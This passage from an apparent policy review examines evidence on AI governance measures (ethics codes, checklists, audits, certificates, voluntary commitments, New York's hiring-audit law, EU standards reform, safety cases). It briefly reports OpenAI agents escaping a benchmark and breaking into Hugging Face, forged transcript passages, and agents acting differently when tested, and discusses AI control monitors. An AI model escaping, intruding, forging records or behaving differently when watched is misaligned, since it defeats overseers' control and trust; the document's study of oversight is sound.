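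The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They attribute the result to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A practitioner who sees a convincing chart may stop investigating. A standard that required developers to use such a tool could therefore leave them with a worse understanding of their own model.

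In the other study, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked engineers to think aloud while they worked with unfamiliar training data for facial recognition. Some had a datasheet, a document that records why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected it and what it is suitable for. These engineers noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one, and relied heavily on the datasheet to work out what a problem involved.

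A datasheet may have helped because it gave engineers facts they lacked, whereas the interpretability tools seemed to let practitioners avoid thinking. Two experiments are too few to establish this. Noticing problems is also not enough to get them fixed, since the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had noticed many that their companies then left alone.

### Codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture,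 and showed them a short version. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then read 11 dilemmas and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who had not were willing to write software that evades a test. The code made no statistically significant difference to answers on any dilemma, among students or professionals.

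The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because with groups of this size a gap of up to about 19 percentage points can arise by chance. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50 per cent of those without it. This gap was not significant after McNamara and colleagues corrected for testing 11 dilemmas, which makes a chance finding more likely. It would probably have been significant in a study with a single dilemma.

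The comparison group had also heard that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to that general message. It measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do under pressure from a deadline and a manager. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code, while others found no effect.

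Seger's argument that principles shape the culture in which developers work is compatible with this result, because reading a code before a questionnaire is very different from spending years at a company that takes one seriously. But emailing principles to new employees and doing nothing else is much closer to what the experiment tested than to what Seger describes.

McNamara and colleagues also tested whether knowing about a real scandal affects people's choices. When asked whether they recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them was willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Knowing about a real case might make people more careful, or careful people might follow the news more closely. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not randomly assign which students knew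 about the scandal.

### Whether more detail helps

Perhaps the ACM code failed because it was too general. *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more specific rules work better. The 124 participants were taking a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning, and most had some work experience. Each spent about eight hours designing explanations for a hypothetical smartphone device that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A nurse or volunteer would use the device in a mobile clinic or a patient's home.

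The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six policies. The short versions contained a single sentence from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for explanations that are "clear, timely, and accessible". The long versions added a list of specific requirements. For example, documentation for untrained users had to avoid technical language and stay at an American eighth-grade reading level (about age 13). Some policies also stated a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity, but including one made almost no difference.

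The extra detail helped with some items. Participants were more likely to describe the device's limitations, ways to reduce them and how to report harm when their policy asked for this information. These differences were statistically significant, but compliance was low even among people with the long policy.

The policies' level of detail made no measurable difference to whether patients or nurses could understand the explanations. The researchers judged only 2 per cent of the submissions clear and accessible to their intended audience. Nearly all participants highlighted the parts of the eye image that had influenced the model, but many did not explain how to read the highlighting. Almost none named the organisation responsible for the device, although every policy required it and a single line would have been enough.

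Participants were poor judges of their own compliance. Thirty-one claimed to have evidence that their language was clear and accessible, but the researchers agreed with only two. No one offered a readability score, though free software can calculate one in seconds. One participant called the language "very plain" because it explained what a confusion matrix is (a table of a model's correct and incorrect predictions). Many of these explanations would have passed under a standard that accepts developers' own statements of compliance.

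Professional developers might do better because they would probably know more about eye disease and talk to users more often. Some participants also compared their policies with one another, which could have hidden part of the benefit of a detailed policy. The most important limitation is that the course required participants to discuss their compliance but did not grade it, so the experiment shows what detailed rules accomplish when there is no penalty for ignoring them. Abba Omar and colleagues conclude that a policy needs training or enforcement to be effective.

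There is some evidence that requiring developers to use an ethics method can change their conduct. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) studied developers who had to use RESOLVEDD, a method for making ethical decisions that comes from business ethics. The developers considered ethics in their projects and showed more responsibility, though this is a much weaker result than building a safer product.

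### Checklists and internal audits

A checklist is a simple way to turn a policy into a routine. In 2020, Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for AI fairness. They hoped it would replace improvised checks with a regular process and support employees who raised concerns, but they warned that people could misuse a checklist that did not suit their work.

In the same year, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) proposed a more demanding procedure, an internal audit before a product's launch. A dedicated team of employees checks the product against the company's own principles and writes a report that can recommend abandoning the product. An outside auditor can often see only a system's outputs, whereas employees can examine the training data and earlier versions of the model. But employees depend on the company for their salaries,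 so Raji and colleagues want a fixed method that makes it harder for anyone to distort or dismiss the result.

Raji and colleagues take part of their method from safety engineering, where teams list the ways a design could fail, estimate the consequences of each failure and decide how to prevent it. For a hiring tool, one failure might be rejecting people who took time off to care for a child. The researchers recommend asking engineers how they assessed such a risk, not whether they did, because a yes-or-no question encourages people to just tick a box.

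Raji and colleagues point to aviation, which uses checklists widely and has about one commercial accident per two million flights. But manufacturers, airlines and regulators achieved that record together over many years, so it is impossible to say how much checklists contributed. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that an industry with mature procedures can still fail badly. Raji and colleagues proposed their audit framework but did not test whether audited AI products cause less harm.

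In the earlier research that Deng and colleagues reviewed, fairness checklists rarely became part of daily work. In 2024, Madaio and colleagues found data scientists and product managers adapting checklist items to their own tools and workflows. Akbar and colleagues reported the same year that organisations were moving from voluntary guidelines to mandatory checklists and internal audits. Some companies have also set up boards to review algorithms, but these are still rare and often lack clear authority or money.

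These studies show that more people use checklists. Some practitioners say such guidance revealed risks they had overlooked, but many others fear that the work is becoming a box-ticking exercise. Both groups could be right about their own companies. To find out how a checklist affects products, researchers would have to compare the products of teams that use it with those of similar teams that do not.

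### Certificates

An outside certificate should be harder to fake than an internal checklist, because an independent auditor has to approve it. The main certificate for AI is for ISO/IEC 42001. The standard dates from December 2023 and such certificates usually last three years, so there has been little time to measure its effects. ISO's standards for environmental management (ISO 14001) and quality management (ISO 9001) have a longer record.

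Some of the evidence is encouraging. Potoski and Prakash analysed about 3,700 American facilities in 2005 and found that adopting ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. In 2010, Levine and Toffel studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

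Neither study assigned certificates at random. A well-run company is more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive, and matching it with a similar company accounts only for the differences that researchers can observe.

Other research found that organisations can get certified without changing their habits much. In 2007, Boiral examined nine organisations with ISO 14001 certificates and described behaviour that was mainly for show. Such an organisation can keep its documents in order for the auditor while its daily work follows other rules. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, the team that completed its AI assessment after the project did much the same.

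All three are process standards that let an organisation set many of its own objectives, so the comparison with AI is fairly close in that respect. But American factories had to comply with environmental laws whether or not they held a certificate, and regulators recorded their violations. A better management system could help a factory comply, and researchers could check whether it did. An AI company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has few comparable legal limits to meet, and no public register records how often its systems fail. The encouraging results for ISO 14001 may therefore depend on legal limits and official records of violations, which AI governance mostly lacks.

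### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Outsiders can embarrass a company that breaks a public promise, even without an auditor. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting them from theft and reporting on their limitations.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 supported a "yes". Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

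The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, while Apple came last with 13 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (A passage in the paper's results gives 22.9 per cent, but the scores it reports for individual companies rule that out.)

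A zero does not prove that a company protects its models badly. The company may be withholding details of its defences that could help an attacker, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, so a company could keep most of its promises and still score poorly. The scores can also be too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92 per cent, partly because companies that do not make image or audio models received the points automatically. The average among the eight companies that do make them was 84 per cent.

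Vague wording was another problem. For example, the companies had promised to protect children without specifying how. Meta received the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria before scoring the companies, and so supplied the operational standard that the White House had left out.

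The study has no scores from before the companies signed, so even a perfect score would not show that a promise had changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the promises partly described what those companies were already doing.

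It is also hard to tell whether the promises that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 changed their conduct. The main promise was to publish a frontier safety framework, which is easy to check. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published a framework by the time Stelling and colleagues scored them in 2025. Some of the 12 may have published because of the promise, but Anthropic had published its framework eight months before the summit. The low scores also suggest that a company can keep this promise without putting much in its framework.

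### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates or employees. The auditor compares each race and sex category with the most successful one, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

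This is more specific than most AI rules, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 has to publish the number but can, under this law, keep using the tool.

Few employers published audits or notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites Groves and colleagues, who counted only 19 audits in the first six months. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audits, fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

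Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the low number does not prove that they broke it. As *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains, the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors.

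Suppose a recruiter sees a computer-generated score next to each application. The law requires an audit if the score counts for more than any other factor, but not if the employer maintains that it counts no more than the interview. The recruiter may in practice interview only people with high scores, but an outsider cannot see this, and the employer does not have to publish its reasons for deciding that the law does not apply.

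The 18 audits are therefore compatible with almost any compliance rate. If 200 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, the compliance rate was 9 per cent, and if only 20 did, it was 90 per cent. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit does not show whether an employer complied with the law or broke it.

Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. Even the perfect hiring tool in the earlier example had a ratio of only 0.76. Publishing this figure would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, and the employer might then have to pay for a study to defend the tool. An employer that decided the law did not apply to it would publish nothing and risk a modest fine if the city disagreed.

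Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated the groups similarly, or employers with worse results may have kept those results private or stopped using the tools. If some employers replaced a tool after a bad audit, the law changed their conduct, but a count of published audits would not show it. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law.

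## How could the middle layer be strengthened, and what speaks against haste?

New York employers could avoid a fairly specific rule because its drafters let them decide whether it applied to them. Tighter drafting would close that loophole. Officials, lawyers and safety engineers have proposed ways to write AI standards faster or better. None of their proposals sets a pass mark, so their value depends largely on whether they would make one easier to agree on or harder to evade.

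### The European plan for faster standards

In a consultation notice, the European Commission (2025) listed slow standard-setting among the main barriers in the EU's single market. On 6 October 2026 it proposed a new regulation to replace the one that has governed European standards since 2012. The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

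The plan sets clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests. Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised technical work, and companies could use interim texts to support a claim of conformity while a committee finished the full standard. If no adequate standard arrived, the Commission could fall back on common specifications. *Omnibus packages*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes these as implementing acts, legal acts that the Commission adopts itself.

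This changes less for AI than it seems to, because the AI Act already allows common specifications, and in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any. Four years would also have been too slow for the original timetable, since four years from the May 2023 request is May 2027, nine months after the high-risk rules were first due to apply.

The four-year figure is a forecast by the institution promoting the law, which Parliament and the Council have yet to approve. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication. A reform that took as long would be published around the start of 2030, two years after the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply.

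Interim texts would reach companies earlier, but any flaws would still be in them. For example, a company that could rely on the draft on risk management would gain some legal support for a limit it had set itself, before anyone had decided whether the clause letting companies set their own limits was good enough to keep.

Before the proposal appeared, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) had also warned, in *Common Specifications*, that a copyright question was unresolved. The standards bodies sell their texts, so the Commission may not be free to copy a half-finished one into law. The Board also feared fragmentation if the EU extended common specifications to more laws before reforming the system as a whole.

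Small-business groups have mixed views of the plan. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a text sponsored by the association SMEunited, warns that the plan could reduce small firms' role in standards work to supporting EU legislation. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which SMEunited and two other groups published in December, welcomes the plan's aims but calls for stronger representation. The proposal obliges standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities more effectively. But faster work can make participation harder. If a committee does six years of work in four, a consumer group with one AI expert has to cover 50% more work each year.

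Supporters have a good argument about software. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) says the old rules adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), a new expert centre would give the system "strategic steering". The plan would also make standards written under EU law free to read. This could matter more for AI than a shorter average standard-setting time, because rejected job applicants and their lawyers could read the rules that a hiring tool is claimed to meet.

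### Lawyers and engineers drafting together

Committees that work faster can still misread the law. A Just Security article proposes that legal and technical staff write each provision of a regulation together. Usually one group drafts the text and the other reviews it, which risks locking in the first group's vocabulary. Something similar happened with the European standards, where officials found basic faults in the experts' drafts shortly before the deadline.

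For a system that screens benefit claims, a lawyer writing the human oversight clause alone might require that officials can oversee the system effectively, while an engineer might require a certain accuracy. Together they would have to agree on what the oversight is for. If its purpose is to catch errors, the clause could require the provider to give officials a set of old claims with known mistakes and report what share of the mistakes they find. If its purpose is to give claimants a reason, the clause would need a different test, perhaps whether an official can name the facts that led to a refusal, because a system might pass one test and fail the other.

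Just Security also suggests that a rule works if a regulator can use it to judge compliance "against something other than the provider's own choices". The clause on catching errors would only partly meet this test. A regulator could repeat the exercise with the same claims, but unless the clause set a minimum share of errors to be caught, the provider would still decide how many missed errors were acceptable.

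The main evidence for joint drafting is the 1978 American hiring guidelines, which combined legal rules with psychologists' methods. They are a good precedent for clarity but a poor one for speed. No drafting method could have prevented the current dispute over what the ban on discrimination means.

Just Security concedes that joint drafting would not give standards bodies more staff or remove the industry's incentive to keep specifications loose. To address the shortage of expertise, it also recommends that research funders encourage projects to produce concepts that both professions can use. For example, a grant for measuring errors in fraud detection would also yield a definition of "error" that a court could apply. This would help future committees more than current ones.

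### Sorting the guidance that already exists

Organisations that want to do better already have plenty of advice, but much of it is hard to find. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, try to organise it in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*. CSET had earlier condensed more than 7,700 recommendations from 52 documents into 258, covering 34 topics. The new guide links these to over 1,200 papers, reports and tools that explain how to carry them out.

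A hospital that wanted to test a chatbot for booking appointments could start with the guide's chapter on testing. It could look up the steps for the whole system, which are separate from those for the data or the underlying model, and see which team would normally carry them out. The guide cites detailed methods and links each step to the recommendation it serves, so staff can explain the reason for each step.

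People do need an index like CSET's guide, since practitioners in many of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed found existing tools and guidelines too abstract. But a better index may not change what organisations do. The data scientists Nahar and colleagues observed mostly ignored the guidance their own governance team had written for them. CSET's guide will probably help most where someone has already decided to do the work and has time for it.

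Crichton and colleagues acknowledge two limits. They stopped collecting resources in late 2025, so the guide leaves out the evaluation that OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The guide is also meant for any sector, and they plan more tailored guidance next. They expect much of the advice to last because AI models are software, which organisations have managed for decades. That argument is convincing for access controls and change logs, but less so for an agent that may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that ordinary software does not have.

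### Safety cases

A developer can follow a lot of good advice and still not know whether the resulting system is safe. Engineers in other industries address this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they have since spread to fields such as healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, and the British government's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

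The argument is what distinguishes a safety case from a folder of test results. Feakins and colleagues criticise a template from the institute's researchers in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Suppose the evidence is that a model failed all 40 of a set of hacking exercises. The developer still has to explain why those failures say anything about real attacks:

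| Step in the argument | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The exercises cover the skills that a new kind of attack would need | Security experts' analysis of past attacks |
| The model had a fair chance of succeeding | Records of its tools and attempts, and a second team that could not raise the score |
| Attackers will not get a more capable version | Protection against theft, and new tests after each update |

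A reviewer can now challenge a particular step, for example by showing that better tools would have let the model solve ten of the exercises. Writing the steps down also shows how doubts accumulate. If each of the three steps is 95 per cent likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. Even if they are all true, "no risk" is too strong a claim, because with no successes in 40 independent exercises, the true success rate on such tasks could still be about 7 per cent, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

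Feakins and colleagues object more fundamentally that AI developers make the safety case too late. Most published proposals concern the decision to release a finished model. In older industries, a safety case starts at the design stage and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the case. For an AI model, an early entry might explain why the developer removed some material about weapons from the training data, or why it accepted a design whose reasoning is harder to read.

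The Hugging Face incident supports this criticism. OpenAI's agents escaped during a benchmark test, so a safety case that covered only release to customers would not have addressed the danger. The comparison with aircraft is limited, however, because an AI developer may not know how a change in training will affect behaviour until it tests the model, whereas an aircraft designer can often predict how a change to a part will affect safety. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI than for an aircraft.

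Developers who must argue for safety may also look mainly for reasons to believe in it. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who thinks AI safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. One influential paper suggested that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the British defence ministry examined risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They answer Greenblatt by saying that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development.

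They also oppose turning successful safety cases into fixed rules, because the method's advantage is that each argument fits its own system. This limits how much safety cases can strengthen the middle layer. A standard could require a developer to write one and specify what it must cover, and an inspector could check that every claim has reasons and evidence. But a safety case concludes that a system is "acceptably" safe, so someone still has to define what is acceptable.

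### Borrowing from medicine, nuclear power and aviation

Safety cases are one of several methods that AI researchers have taken from older industries. Ziosi and colleagues build on their 2025 work, in which they compared frontier AI practices with mature standards in healthcare and other sectors to look for gaps in AI guidance. They also cite Campos and colleagues, who in the same year adapted practices from nuclear power and aviation into a single framework for managing AI risks.

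AI standards could usefully borrow a definition of risk from existing standards. ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of an organisation's own objectives, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on writing safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Suppose a company insures itself against lawsuits over its chatbot's medical advice. This counts as treating the risk under ISO 31000 because it protects the company's finances, but it doesn't reduce the risk under Guide 51 because a patient who follows bad advice is just as likely to be hurt. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the Guide 51 approach for frontier AI, and the European draft on risk management also follows the product-safety tradition.

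Mature safety standards usually start from a product's intended use, which makes them hard to borrow from for general-purpose models. The maker of an infusion pump can state its intended use in a sentence, but the maker of a general-purpose model has to consider poems, legal advice, computer code, whatever customers build next, and deliberate misuse. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

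Borrowing should therefore work better for a particular product than for the model inside it. A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise X-ray reports knows who will read the summaries and what could happen if one omits a tumour, so it can follow much of the usual procedure for medical equipment. The model's developer does not know either of these things. The good safety records of aviation and nuclear power are also only weak evidence that any single method works, because those industries combine many methods with inspectors, licences and accident investigations.

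### Institutes and independent verifiers

Standards committees rarely run laboratories, and research teams have little reason to turn their tools into stable tests. A government institute could turn research tools into such tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute already comes close to doing so. Besides the template on cyberattacks, its researchers have sketched a safety case for AI control, which means relying on safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to get round them.

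Such an institute could, for example, take a monitor that detects when agents exceed their authority and run it on records from several companies. Its staff would check a sample by hand, publish how many violations the monitor missed for each model, and repeat the test when the models changed. A standard could then refer to the institute's latest test instead of including one that would soon be obsolete. Ziosi and colleagues list easily updated technical guidance, from the institute and an industry group, among the approaches that people are already pursuing.

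An independent organisation could also do the checking. METR found forged passages in the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, but its work depended on permission. It could not question the main model behind the break-in, and Anthropic's redactions limited what it could publish. Verifiers with a legal right of access would not have to negotiate for each document.

The main difficulty is keeping verifiers independent. If a developer pays the verifier, the verifier has a financial reason to be lenient. If a government pays, the verifier's priorities can change when the government does, as happened to the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. Official status can also give a weak method more influence than it deserves. For example, if Feakins and colleagues are right that the argument in the British template is missing a step, companies that copied it in good faith would repeat the omission.

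### The case for waiting

Standards written now could lock in poor methods. Ziosi and colleagues point to a lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to rapid technical change. They also note that the main international standards on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address systems built for particular tasks. Both date from 2023, but committees did most of the work on them before general-purpose models became prominent. An organisation certified today may have followed a procedure that was not designed for the model it uses.

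Early standards can also favour the companies that help to write them. Before the EU adopted the AI Act, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argued that safety researchers should get involved in standards work, but they listed the risk of industry capture first among its drawbacks. Company employees are heavily represented in standards bodies, and formal standards encourage uniformity rather than experiments. If a committee adopts a testing method that one large developer already uses, that developer doesn't have to change anything, while a smaller competitor with a different and possibly better method has to pay to use both methods.

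A reader who had written an earlier report on the subject wrote in a reply to the article that standards rarely influence the most advanced companies and mostly spread those companies' practices to everyone else. This is valuable when the leading companies have solved a problem. But for risks that arise first in the newest models, a standard copied from those companies might only certify what they already planned to do.

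Certification can also produce documents that nobody uses. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written to confirm a decision that managers have already made. Their long experience with it suggests that the problem persists as an industry matures. It may be worse in a young industry, where inspectors have seen few good safety cases and cannot easily recognise one that lacks substance.

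A committee can also settle a question of rights without intending to. In *The Narrowing of Values*, Moats describes fieldwork at a Finnish start-up that wanted to put AI ethics into practice. The company considered several principles and chose transparency because it seemed to make the others possible. It consulted developers, city governments and members of the public about what to include, then built a public register of the AI systems that Helsinki and Amsterdam use. By the end, "transparency" meant that organisations reported information about themselves, though it could have meant letting outsiders inspect their records.

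Moats does not think anyone acted in bad faith. Putting a value into practice requires the cooperation of interested parties, who inevitably steer what it comes to mean. Some narrowing is unavoidable, so Moats asks how easily outsiders can reverse it. A city can add a column to its register within a month, but a harmonised standard is much harder to change because companies will have paid to comply with it and the law protects those that comply.

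### What happens during the delay

The counterargument is that someone makes these decisions even without a standard. Each provider then chooses its own method, and will choose one that suits it. It may also produce paperwork to protect itself, and decide what fairness or transparency requires with even fewer people involved than a committee would have. Providers bear some of the risk, but Just Security argues that the greatest burden falls on the people their systems affect.

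This reply is a strong argument against waiting for its own sake, but it does not justify every early standard. A provider's internal rule covers only that provider, and a regulator can challenge it without first overcoming a presumption of conformity. A cited standard that let each provider choose its own limit would make those limits harder to challenge without changing who sets them. People affected by the system could then be worse off than with no standard. The test that Just Security proposes for rules separates an early standard that gives regulators something to measure against from one that merely protects providers from challenge.

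Scientific uncertainty also justifies postponing only some of the work. Ziosi and colleagues describe three types of open problem, and only one stems from a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Waiting for better research will not make a company apply existing good practice, and it will not settle how many honest claimants a fraud detector may flag. A requirement to preserve models after serious incidents, for example, does not depend on better interpretability tools, but a numerical limit on deception would be premature because nobody can yet measure deception reliably enough.

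O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a way to prepare without fixing the content of standards too soon. They recommend examining whether existing standards bodies can handle advanced AI and, if not, designing a new one. It would publish its standards free of charge, update them very quickly and state how much each one reduces the worst risks. It would also forbid companies to infer that a system is safe merely because they have completed a checklist. They expect building such a body to take several years and doubt that anyone could simply add it once researchers had found the solutions.

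Their plan assumes that researchers can be spared to staff such a body, and they admit that safety specialists' time is very valuable. It also needs governments to give the body's standards legal force. Without either, Just Security expects the gap to narrow more slowly, through a first generation of standards whose failures are repaired after major cases. The Dutch tax authority last ran its risk model in November 2019, and the finance ministry was still reporting on compensation for the parents in 2026.
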